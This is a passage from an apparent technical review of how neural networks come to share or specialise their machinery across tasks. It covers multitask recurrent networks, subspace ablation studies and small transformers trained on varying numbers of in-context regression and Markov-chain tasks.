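Here v and w are the activations for the two images, and the double bars mean vector length. In a network with a separate module for each digit, many activations should stay the same, so the score should be low. The score averaged 0.68 with the fixed goal and about 0.55 with varying goals, over about four runs each. Training with varying goals failed completely once or twice.

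The drop of about 20% is weak evidence that varying goals affected the networks. The reader was not satisfied with the measure, which would also fall if a network became less sensitive to both digits without separating them. So few runs on a single small architecture can't establish much.

The experiment also depended on slow switching. If a and b had changed with every example, the best prediction under squared error would have been zero for every image, because positive and negative values cancel out on average, and the network could have made that prediction without reading the digits. Supplying a and b as inputs would solve this problem, because the network could then learn one fixed function of the image and the two numbers, much as a language model learns one function of a text and the instruction before it. That version would show whether varied tasks encourage separate digit readers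 when the task is part of the network's input, but the reader's comparison did not include it.

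## Recurrent networks told which task to do

Researchers can extend the AND/OR example, with its extra input c, by training one network on many tasks at once and giving it an input that identifies the current one. Neuroscientists do this to study how a single brain circuit could perform many tasks. They use *recurrent networks*, in which each unit's activity at one moment feeds into the other units at the next.

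These networks are a cleaner test than evolved circuits. They learn by gradient descent on a fixed loss, the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one. The tasks come in random order with a cue on every trial, so, as in the AND/OR example, a network gains nothing from being easy to rewire. If modules appear anyway, they must have a different cause from the one proposed for modularly varying goals. The main difference from a language model is that the cue is explicit and stays on for the whole trial, so the network only has to execute the task, not infer it.

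Leaving out noise, the activity h of the units changes from one time step to the next according to

$$h_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,h_t+\alpha f\!\left(W_{\text{rec}}h_t+W_{\text{in}}u_t+b\right)$$

where u is the input, the W's are matrices of weights, b is a constant for each unit, α sets how quickly activity changes, and f is the *activation function*, which turns a unit's total input into its activity. The part of u that names the task is a row of zeros with a single 1. Multiplying it by W_in picks out one column of that matrix, so naming a task adds one fixed number to the input of each unit. If two tasks show the same stimulus, nothing else in the input distinguishes them.

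### Clusters for shared steps

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2019. Its researchers trained single networks of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks, most of which came from laboratory studies of animals. The stimuli were directions on a circle, which appeared in either of two channels representing something like motion and colour. These five tasks give an idea of the set:

| Task | Correct response |
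|---|---|
| Go | The direction of the stimulus |
| Anti | The opposite direction |
| DM1 | The direction of the stronger of two stimuli in channel 1 |
| Context DM1 | The same, with stimuli in channel 2 that don't count |
| Delayed DM1 | The same as DM1, but with a delay between the two stimuli |

To find out which units a task used, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied across the stimuli of that task. A unit that responds identically to every stimulus carries no information about the stimulus. For unit i and tasks A and B, with variances V_i(A) and V_i(B), they defined the *fractional task variance* as

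$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B)=\frac{V_i(A)-V_i(B)}{V_i(A)+V_i(B)}$$

This measure is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A value of 0.5 means the unit's variance is three times as large in A as in B.

The units fell into about 15 clusters, and each cluster's activity varied mainly in one subset of the tasks. The researchers then silenced the clusters one at a time and found that one was specialised for the Anti tasks, two for decisions about channel 1 and channel 2, and another for both ordinary and delayed decisions. The clusters therefore matched steps shared by several tasks, and most tasks needed more than one cluster.

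The two context-dependent decision tasks show how the cue worked. One group of units was active when only channel 1 counted, a second when only channel 2 counted, and a third in both cases. Silencing the first group made the network fail at Context DM1, the channel 1 task, but left the other decision tasks intact, while silencing the third impaired every decision task. A cue adds a fixed number to each unit's input, and the cue for the channel 2 task had strong negative weights to the first group, which kept those units silent. The cue therefore controlled which units could feed a shared decision stage.

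However, this result depended heavily on the activation function. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings. Some used *ReLU*, which replaces negative inputs with zero, or *softplus*, a smooth version of it, and more than 80% of these had more than five clusters. Others used *tanh*, which squeezes activity between −1 and 1, or a rectified tanh that also removes negative values, and about 80% of these had only two clusters, the fewest the clustering method allowed. The starting weights and the penalties on weights and activity mattered much less. Networks could therefore learn the same tasks, with the same cue and loss, without forming these clusters.

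The researchers also trained some networks on a smaller set of tasks one after another, using a method that protects weights important for earlier tasks. In these networks, most units were active in both context-dependent tasks, and the sharp division into groups largely disappeared. The protection may have caused this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training order. Still, specialisation was sharpest when the tasks were shuffled, so the weights could not adapt to each task in turn.

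### Patterns of activity that several tasks reuse

The clusters show where a computation happens but not how it works. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied how it works in networks trained on 15 similar tasks by looking for *fixed points*, patterns of activity that stay unchanged as long as the input does. If activity near a fixed point moves towards it, the point is an *attractor*. A ring of attractors can store a direction after the stimulus has gone, just as a ball can rest anywhere along a circular groove. Driscoll and colleagues use the term *dynamical motif* for an arrangement of fixed points, and the activity around it, that carries out a particular computation.

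Their simplest multitask network learned two tasks. Both showed a direction, removed it, and later required a response, which was the same direction in MemoryPro and the opposite one in MemoryAnti. To test whether the tasks used the same fixed points, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input gradually from one cue to the other:

$$u(\beta)=(1-\beta)\,u_{\text{Anti}}+\beta\,u_{\text{Pro}}$$

They increased β from 0 to 1 in small steps and located the fixed points at each step. They counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly throughout, without vanishing or changing character. The ring that stored the direction met this criterion. The two tasks diverged only while the stimulus was present, when a small shift in an unstable fixed point sent the activity towards one side of the ring or the other. After that, both tasks used the same ring for memory and response.

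To test whether networks share components only because they have few of them, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large and removed the noise. These networks still shared their motifs, which counts against limited capacity as the only reason for reuse. Limited capacity was one of the two reasons suggested above for expecting reuse in pretraining. The other, limited training time, could still apply, since a network that already has a working ring for one task has little to gain from building a second. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the common structure of the tasks is responsible, perhaps along with the way gradient descent learns.

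Sharing was also selective. Two tasks that required categorizing a stimulus used the same pair of attractors, one for each category. While the stimulus was present, the method detected no sharing between an Anti task with a delayed response and a Pro task with an immediate one. Three of the 15 tasks had at least one stage with its own motif. The evidence for separation is weaker than the evidence for sharing, because a different route between two cues might have revealed a smooth transition that the straight route missed.

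In networks with softplus units, clusters of units implemented these motifs. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced a cluster that was active during delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, silencing the cluster hardly moved the fixed points while the stimulus was present, but at response time the ring no longer rotated into the directions that drive the output. The network still processed the stimulus normally but could not turn it into a response. Clusters matched motifs only approximately, and for two of the six lesions the team had to combine neighbouring clusters.

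The networks could also reuse their motifs in a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze the existing weights, and then trained only the input weights for a new cue. In a network of 256 units, that means training 256 weights while the 65,536 recurrent weights stay fixed. The networks learned MemoryAnti this way, and they learned it about as quickly and as well when first trained on only two tasks, one with an Anti response and one with a memory period. Learning was much slower and less reliable when the earlier training included memory but not Anti responses. On two matching tasks with unusual motifs, networks trained this way never performed as well as a fully trained network.

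In the 2019 networks, simple arithmetic on the cues sometimes worked too. Adding the Anti cue to the delayed Go cue and subtracting the Go cue made a network perform the delayed Anti task, which it had learned with a separate cue. The same arithmetic failed for tasks that involved matching stimuli.

The clusters and the shared motifs are consistent if each module corresponds to a step within tasks rather than to a whole task. A ring that stores a direction is a module because it does one job, and removing it has little effect on tasks that do not involve that job. It is not specific to any one task, and the cue determines whether activity reaches it and from which starting point. Of the possible outcomes, these networks are therefore closest to having a module for each sub-problem. The ring is not task-general in the stricter sense, because it does the same work in every task that uses it.

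### Separate neurons and separate directions

The tanh networks performed their tasks without clear clusters. Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of tasks in them and concluded that the clusters were present but not aligned with individual units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this idea by ablation in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They distinguish three levels at which a network can be modular, and two neurons are enough to illustrate them.

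1. **Separate neurons.** Task A uses one neuron and task B uses the other. Silencing either neuron damages only one task.
2. **Separate directions after a rotation.** In task A the two neurons rise and fall together, along the direction (1, 1). In task B one rises as the other falls, along (1, −1). Silencing either neuron damages both tasks, but after a rotation of 45 degrees each task has an axis to itself.
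3. **Separate directions after a general linear map.** Task A uses the direction (1, 0) and task B uses (1, 1). These are not at right angles, so no rotation can give each its own axis. If the tasks contribute amounts a and b, the neurons' activities are a + b and b. The second neuron then gives b, and subtracting it from the first gives a.

For each pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues fitted a matrix Q that turned the network's activity into three blocks of numbers, one for each of the two tasks and one for everything else. They trained Q so that a linear readout could produce the correct response for each task from that task's block alone. Then they ran the network on new trials. At every time step they applied Q, set one block to zero, and used the inverse of Q to convert the result back into network activity.

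The evidence they wanted was a *double dissociation*, in which removing one block harms only the first task and removing the other harms only the second. Their score for it is

$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\{\min(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)-\max(\delta_1,\delta_2),\;0\}$$

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the drops in accuracy that each removal should cause, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the unwanted drops on the other task. In one experiment, networks saw noisy motion and colour together, and a cue indicated which to report. Accuracy was about 87% on both. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion to 51% and on colour to 84%. Removing the colour block reduced accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. The smaller intended drop was 31.4 percentage points and the larger unwanted drop 3.6, which gives a score of 0.28. Guessing would be right half the time, so even a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37 here.

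For their main test, Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 of the 2019 tasks and compared Anti with DM1, which have no computations in common. They counted a unit as specialised if its fractional task variance was above 0.5 or below −0.5. By this measure, 74% of units were specialised in softplus networks and 30% in tanh networks. The dissociation scores were:

| What the researchers removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
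|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Separate directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Separate directions after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for better sets of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Silencing neurons in a tanh network would therefore have revealed no modules, although the two tasks were separable along other directions. Similarly, if ablating a set of neurons in a language model harms every task, the tasks may still occupy separate directions within those neurons.

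A general linear map on 256 units has 65,536 adjustable parameters, so it might find a separation in almost anything. The fitting procedure itself also produces part of the rise from one level to the next, because each more flexible fit started from a less flexible one and kept the version that did best on a proxy for the final score.

As a control, Saha and colleagues tested pairs of related tasks, in which one task was the other plus a delay or both relied on the same comparison. The highest score at any setting of the linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the fitted ones scored 0.0009 on average, and maps fitted to shuffled targets scored 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the correct targets. The test on Anti and DM1 did not include random maps or shuffled targets, so the evidence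 against an artefact there is the failure on related tasks and the use of new trials.

These controls make it unlikely that the fitting procedure finds modules in noise, but they do not rule out separability that comes from geometry alone. Two random 15-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space almost certainly meet only at the origin, so a linear map can delete one and leave the other unchanged. Two unrelated tasks with fairly simple activity would therefore be separable at the third level almost by default. The high score for Anti and DM1 shows mainly that training did not force them into the same directions. The contrast with related tasks is more informative because it suggests that tasks with shared computations also share directions.

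In the motion and colour networks, the two tasks are partly separate and partly shared. Rotations failed to separate them, and only the general linear map succeeded. When Saha and colleagues removed the third block, which was assigned to neither task, accuracy on both tasks fell to about 72%, so both depended on something outside their own blocks. Finding where information is present also isn't enough to show that a task depends on it. Activity along a single direction predicted about three quarters of the variation in the motion signal, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

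Saha and colleagues also applied their method to three language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights, looking for separate directions for a sentence's grammar and its meaning. They fitted the map on pairs of sentences that shared either grammar or meaning, but not both. For instance, "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" has the same grammar as a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes. They then checked whether a new sentence's numbers in each block were close to those of other sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning.

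In the largest model, GPT-2 XL, reordering the existing coordinates gave neither block an advantage at finding its own kind of match. With a general linear map, the grammar block's advantage on grammar was 0.95 and the meaning block's advantage on meaning was 0.79, on a scale where 1 means the other block found no matches at all. Although the paper's abstract refers to ablation, these scores come only from finding similar sentences. Saha and colleagues did not remove a block and measure what the language model could no longer do, and they call such behavioural tests a natural next step. Grammar and meaning are not alternative tasks either, since nearly every text requires both. The result shows that a language model can keep two kinds of information in separate directions, but not that it has separate mechanisms for separate tasks.

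### What lines modules up with neurons

The separate directions coincide with neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. To explain this, Driscoll and colleagues propose that computations that might interfere with one another need activity patterns at right angles. Softplus activity can't be negative, so two patterns are at right angles only if they use separate units. Any unit active in both would make their dot product positive. Tanh activity can be negative, so patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can be at right angles while using the same units.

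The 2019 results don't fully fit this explanation. Rectified tanh units are never negative either, yet most networks that used them had only two clusters. Unlike ReLU and softplus units, rectified tanh units have an upper limit on their activity, which may also matter.

Experiments with other kinds of network also point to the activation function, along with the penalties used in training. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with three hidden layers to compute four independent functions, each of a different input. With ordinary training, the early layers mixed the inputs and the later ones separated them again. A squared penalty on the weights cannot prevent this, because rotating a hidden layer's activity and adjusting the next set of weights to match leaves the penalty unchanged.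 The two-by-two matrix example had no hidden layer to rotate.

Qian and colleagues did get modules when they added noise that grew with each unit's activity. Noise of constant size had no such effect. For a network with one hidden layer, they showed that the noise adds a term to the expected loss of the form

$$\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{k}$$

where h_j is the activity of hidden unit j, W_ij is its weight to output i, σ is the strength of the noise, and k sets how quickly the noise grows with activity. If k is 0, this is the ordinary squared penalty. If k is 1 or 2, a unit is expensive when it is both very active and strongly connected, and rotating the activity generally changes the total. Training on this penalty directly, without noise, also produced modules. It worked well with ReLU units, less so with tanh units, whose activity levels off, and the networks needed plenty of training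 data.

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) penalised the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares. This encourages *sparsity*, meaning that many weights become zero or nearly so. Suppose a unit has to produce 1 from two inputs of 1 and 0.9. The squared penalty is smallest with weights of about 0.55 and 0.50, which use both inputs. The absolute penalty is smallest with weights of 1 and 0, which remove the second connection.

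The main network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. It received two seven-bit strings, a and b, and computed five results: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). To find out which rules a weight served, Shi and colleagues set it to zero and measured how much each of the five outputs changed. Let p_r be rule r's share of the total change, after adjusting for the size of each output. The weight's specialisation is then

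$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\tfrac15}{1-\tfrac15}$$

A weight that affects only one rule scores 1, and one that affects all five equally scores 0. A weight that affects just two rules, both equally, scores 0.375. A layer's score is the average of its important weights' scores, with larger effects counting for more.

Without a penalty, the deepest block of weights scored 0.277 at the end of training, about the same as the first. It scored 0.481 at a penalty strength of 1 and 0.883 at a strength of 5. Most of the change was gradual, and at strength 5 the deepest block had reached only 0.516 after the first fifth of training. A strength of 10 brought no further gain, and the first block remained weakly specialised throughout. A squared penalty of strength 5 produced less specialisation in the deeper layers than the absolute one. The network therefore shared its early processing and specialised its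 late processing, but only when training discouraged unnecessary connections.

Unlike a language model, this network computes all five rules for every input and has no cue that selects one of them. Each rule also has its own set of outputs, which gives the last layers an obvious way to divide, whereas a language model uses the same output vocabulary for every task. The experiment therefore tests how a network divides its weights among answers it must always give, and does not address how a network would change its processing when the task changes.

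The separate outputs also weaken another of the paper's tests. Shi and colleagues kept only the weights important for one rule and found that the network still performed that rule but did worse on the others. This procedure also removed the other rules' output weights, so performance on those rules would have dropped even if the hidden layers had been entirely shared.

As a stricter test, Shi and colleagues recombined the parts. They extracted the weights for addition and for multiplication, fed the output of the first into the second together with a, and recovered a(a + b) without retraining. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, this worked at least as well as the complete network did on that rule. It also worked without a penalty, although the extracted parts were then much larger. However, the researchers chose how to combine the parts and rounded the intermediate results to zeros and ones.

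Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wu and others that links modularity in multitask recurrent networks to the demands of the tasks, the network's capacity and the way its connections grow. The form of the inputs may matter too. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) describes Johnston and Fusi's finding that explicit modules emerged most clearly when the input had few independent directions. When there were many, a simple readout could solve even complex tasks without separate modules.

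Korte and colleagues' own experiment suggests something similar, although they built the modules in and trained on the tasks in sequence. Two separate modules organised the tasks differently from a single network only when the starting weights were small, which led to activity with few independent directions. A language model's internal activity has thousands of dimensions, so if these findings carry over, such a model would have less need for explicit modules than the small networks in which researchers have found them.

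## Small transformers trained on few or many tasks

The recurrent networks had an input that named the task. To study networks that have to infer the task from examples alone, researchers train small transformers from scratch on sequences of examples, where each sequence follows a hidden rule.

The most common set-up is *in-context linear regression*. For each sequence, a program picks a hidden weight vector w, generates random inputs x, and computes outputs y = w·x plus some noise. The transformer reads x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and after each x it predicts the matching y. Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions instead of the language-modeling loss. Each w is a separate task, so researchers can choose exactly how many tasks appear in training and then test the transformer on tasks it has never seen.

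### Stored tasks or a general method

One way to solve the problem is to store the training tasks. Suppose training used M weight vectors, w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴹ⁾, all equally common. After seeing some pairs, the best estimate of the current w is an average of the stored vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

$$\hat w_{\text{stored}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

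Here σ² is the noise variance, and a stored vector gets more weight the better it fits the pairs so far. This is the mixture formula again, with the list of training tasks as the prior.

The alternative is *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that finds the best-fitting w while pulling it slightly towards zero. If the rows of X are the inputs so far and y holds their outputs, the estimate is

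$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\left(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

This formula contains no list of tasks. Ridge regression is the best possible predictor when w comes from a standard normal distribution, which can produce any weight vector.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the stored-task solution and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the stored slopes are +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only pair so far is x = 1, y = 0.4. The slope +1 misses this point by 0.6 and the slope −1 misses it by 1.4, so their weights are in the ratio exp(−0.72) to exp(−3.92), which gives +1 a probability of 0.96. For a new query x = 1, the stored-task solution predicts 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, while ridge regression predicts 0.4/(1 + 0.25) = 0.32.

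If the slope must be 1 or −1, 0.92 is the right prediction. Its expected squared error, leaving out the noise in the new y, is 0.15, compared with 0.51 for ridge. If the true slope is 0.4, ridge is off by 0.08 and the stored-task solution by 0.52. More data makes the stored-task solution worse in this case. After four pairs like the first one, ridge predicts 0.38, while the stored-task solution puts almost all the probability on a slope of 1.

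No predictor can achieve a lower loss on the training tasks than the stored-task solution, so a network that minimised its training loss perfectly would never learn ridge regression from a finite list of tasks.

### How many tasks it takes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with the stored-task solution and ridge regression. Each task's weight vector had eight dimensions, and each sequence had up to 16 pairs. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the stored-task solution, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression.

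To test whether this change was gradual or a real switch, they increased the number of sequences per task. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below it, the extra training moved the network away from ridge, as one would expect if more practice on the same tasks makes a network specialise in them. Above it, the extra training moved the network closer to ridge, even though the stored-task solution would have given a lower training loss.

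Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had stored a blurred version of a task list too long to memorise. They modified the stored-task formula by replacing each task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They also tested transformers on weight vectors halfway between two training tasks. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better there than the original stored-task formula, while one trained on 32,768 matched ridge.

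The threshold depends on the network and the problem. A smaller transformer switched between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension. A network therefore doesn't need to see anything close to every task to learn a method that works for all of them.

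Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had earlier found a similar progression with images of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every image with one random matrix and shuffled the labels. The transformer saw a series of labelled images and had to label the next one.

A small transformer trained on few tasks memorised them all and labelled images correctly from the start, so further examples didn't help. With more tasks, it improved as it saw more examples in a sequence, but only on tasks from its training, which suggests that it was identifying the task from the examples. With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on tasks it had never seen. After training only on digits, it could label pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy once it had seen 99 examples, compared with 10% for guessing.

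Kirsch and colleagues also trained ordinary networks that received one image at a time and so couldn't learn from examples. The number of tasks these networks could handle grew in proportion to their size. Storing each task uses up some capacity, whereas a general method has to be learned only once. Reuse is expected for the same reason in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model of search, though the transformer here learned a way of learning from examples, which may not involve search.

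### Fit against complexity

If storing the tasks always gives a lower training loss, why does a network ever learn anything else? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. They model the network's output as a blend of the two solutions, and the log-odds in favour of the stored-task one as

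$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{stored}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{general}}^{\beta}\big)$$

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with stored tasks. Each K is the complexity of a solution, estimated as the compressed file size of its code and data. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained transformers.

At the start of training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler general method wins. The evidence for the stored-task solution then builds up until η reaches zero, at

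$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{stored}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{general}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

A longer list of tasks is more complex to store, which raises the numerator. It also covers the space of tasks more densely, so knowing the list helps less and ΔL shrinks. Both effects delay the switch, and the exponent amplifies them. If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would make the general method last four times as long. In the experiments, the time before the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts.

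Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and predicting draws from urns of coloured balls. In regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions without using the transformers' weights. They also found that wider networks relied more on stored tasks, which the formula captures through a smaller penalty on complexity. This agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found in larger models. However, compressed file size is a rough measure of how hard something is for a transformer to implement, and the formula allows only two solutions.

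Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, reach a similar picture without fitting any constants. In their model, each document has a hidden topic, which is just a set of probabilities for the V words in the vocabulary. A general predictor can count the words so far and estimate the probability of word a as

$$\frac{\text{count of }a+1}{t+V}$$

after t words. Learning a linear rule like this from data means estimating about V² numbers, however many topics there are. A specialised predictor has to learn the word probabilities of all M topics, which is M(V − 1) numbers. With 32 words and 512 topics, that is about 1,000 numbers for the general predictor and 16,000 for the specialised one.

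Cagnetta and Christensen show that an ideal learner's excess loss, compared with a predictor that already knows the topics, is approximately the number of unknown values, M(V − 1), divided by twice the number of training tokens. With ten training tokens per unknown value, the excess loss is about 0.05. Their transformers learned the general predictor first, then specialised at about the predicted amount of data.

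### General methods that do not last

Several groups have observed this switch. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on between one and 32,768 regression tasks. The finished network behaved like the stored-task solution with up to 128 tasks, and like ridge regression with 362 or more. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss likewise rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100.

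The evidence is mixed on whether longer training always replaces the general solution with one based on stored tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for four times as long and found that those above the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks move slowly towards stored tasks even when there were many of them. Carroll and colleagues' theory predicts that networks will always abandon ridge regression eventually, but in their experiments networks above the threshold kept it. They suggest limited capacity, too little training or a loss of the network's ability to change as possible reasons.

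Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, favour limited capacity as the explanation. Their sequences came from *Markov chains*, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, and each task was a different table of transition probabilities. A two-layer transformer learned the best general method only when trained on more than about 94 chains, and it later replaced that method with stored chains. The time before this replacement grew steeply with the number of chains, and by extrapolation they expect the general method to last indefinitely above about 7,000 chains.

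The lower threshold appears to depend on which of two circuits forms faster, one that stores individual tasks or one that carries out a general method. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing the network's structure. It rose about tenfold when they fed the identity of the current chain directly into the last block of neurons. An explicit task signal makes storage easier, so a network that has one may keep storing tasks at a level of variety that would otherwise produce a general method. The recurrent networks of the previous section had such a signal throughout.

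*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network that first learned labels from its context and later settled on a hybrid strategy that combined information in the weights with information in the context. The two strategies competed, but they also shared parts of their circuits and could help each other develop.

### One circuit for many stored tasks

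Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in their transformers by cutting one connection at a time, and found that the solution that stores tasks does not have a separate part for each task.

The general method relied on an *induction head*, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and looks at what followed them. This gives an estimate of the transition probabilities for any chain. The stored-task circuit turned each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector and averaged those vectors over the whole sequence. The average served as a task vector, which the last block of neurons combined with the current symbol to produce the probabilities for the next one.

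To test this, the researchers inserted the average from a sequence generated by chain B while the network was reading a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted according to chain B, so the same machinery handled different stored chains, with the task as one of its inputs. This is the result expected of task-general machinery in the replacement test described earlier.

However, the tracing treated each block of neurons as one unit, so some neurons in the last block could still have specialised in particular chains. The two strategies were more clearly divided. Both relied on the first layer to bring forward the previous symbol, but they used the second attention layer differently. Evidence that a network stores its tasks therefore does not show that it has a separate part for each one.

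### Task vectors as averages

Yan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such a network represents the current task. They trained transformers on three kinds of sequence. In one, the tokens were rolls of a biased die, and the die was the hidden task. The other two used linear regression and six-symbol Markov chains.

Let h_t be the network's residual stream at position t in some layer. The task vector for task k is its average over sequences from that task, minus its average over all sequences, in the limit of a long context:

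$$\theta_k=\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid z=k]-\mathbb{E}[h_t]\Big)$$

One can compute an average like this for any way of sorting sequences into groups, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the network uses these vectors. The stronger claim is that, even in a short context, the state of the network is approximately

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}$$

where μ_t is the overall average at that position, ν depends only on the current token, and the coefficients β are non-negative and add up to one. Yan and colleagues propose that each β is close to the posterior probability of its task given the text so far.

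With three dice, the task vectors form the corners of a triangle. Before any rolls, each die has a probability of one third, so the state sits at the triangle's centre, which is the origin because the three vectors add up to zero. If the rolls change the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the state should move to 0.7θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ + 0.1θ₃. After many rolls, it should be close to one corner.

In the trained networks, the coefficients followed the true posterior probabilities, and in most layers the formula accounted for nearly all of the variation in h_t. It was less accurate at the beginning of sequences and in some late layers. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain network, it accounted for only 60% and 52% of the variation, because the contributions of the task and the current symbol were no longer additive.

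Yan and colleagues then moved the state to randomly chosen points in the triangle and checked whether the output changed to the corresponding mixture of tasks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output and the target prediction fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. When they used the same plane but assigned the corners to the wrong tasks, the divergence for the chains was between 0.14 and 0.20. The positions of the corners therefore mattered, as well as the plane they lie in.

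These networks seem to carry out the mixture calculation fairly literally, with an internal record of how probable each task is.

### A separate subspace for unseen tasks

Three task vectors that form a triangle and add up to zero span at most a plane. Describing an arbitrary six-sided die takes five numbers, so a plane has too few dimensions to represent every possible die. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that if the possible tasks vary in many more dimensions than the task vectors span, a network that predicts new tasks accurately cannot keep its representations close to the task vectors' subspace.

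They trained the networks on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks, which made up the rest, to see where the extra information goes. When there were few rare tasks, the networks mostly matched new sequences to stored tasks, but with many they also learned a general method based on statistics of the context, such as the frequency of each roll. The networks tended to store tasks first and learn the general method later, the reverse of the order in Carroll and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because the three common tasks made up so much of the training data. Task frequencies are also very uneven in ordinary text.

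As the number of rare tasks grew, the activity on unseen tasks became nearly perpendicular to the subspace of the three common task vectors. The angle alone is limited evidence, because two random low-dimensional subspaces of a large space are also nearly perpendicular. The change during training is stronger evidence, because the activity started inside the task-vector subspace and left it only in models trained on enough rare tasks.

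The best evidence comes from experiments in which Yan and colleagues subtracted the activity in one subspace at a time and measured how much of the benefit of in-context learning disappeared. They found the second subspace by searching for directions that mattered for held-out sequences from the rare tasks.

| Sequences | Damage to the task-vector subspace: loss on common tasks | The same: loss on unseen tasks | Damage to the other subspace: loss on common tasks | The same: loss on unseen tasks |
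|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | nearly 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A figure of 100% means the network lost all the benefit of its context, and a higher figure means it did worse than it would with no context. Random subspaces of the same size had an effect of only 2% to 3%. For the second subspace, the researchers subtracted more than the full amount of activity, which did more damage than simply removing it. The results still form a clear double dissociation, but only in the middle layers and not in the last ones.

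So a single network can both recognise stored tasks and infer new ones, using largely separate directions in the same activations. This is a kind of modularity, but it separates two ways of inferring the task rather than individual tasks, since the three common tasks share one subspace and all the unseen tasks share another. Yan and colleagues saw similar geometry in pretrained language models but did not test it there by intervening.

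They also examined why the network switches to the general method when there are many rare tasks. Rare tasks always made up 10% of the data in total, so adding more of them left fewer examples of each. When the researchers kept the number of examples per rare task constant, the switch did not occur in the range they could test. Making the network up to 16 times wider only postponed it. They conclude that the network switches because it has too little data per task, not because it lacks capacity.

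That fits Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, where specialising depends on the amount of data per unknown number. It is harder to reconcile with Gibson and colleagues' evidence for a limit on capacity, or with Raventós and colleagues' finding that networks above the threshold moved closer to ridge when they saw more sequences per task. The experiments differ in network size, kind of task and how evenly the tasks occur, so the limiting factor could be data in some cases and capacity in others.

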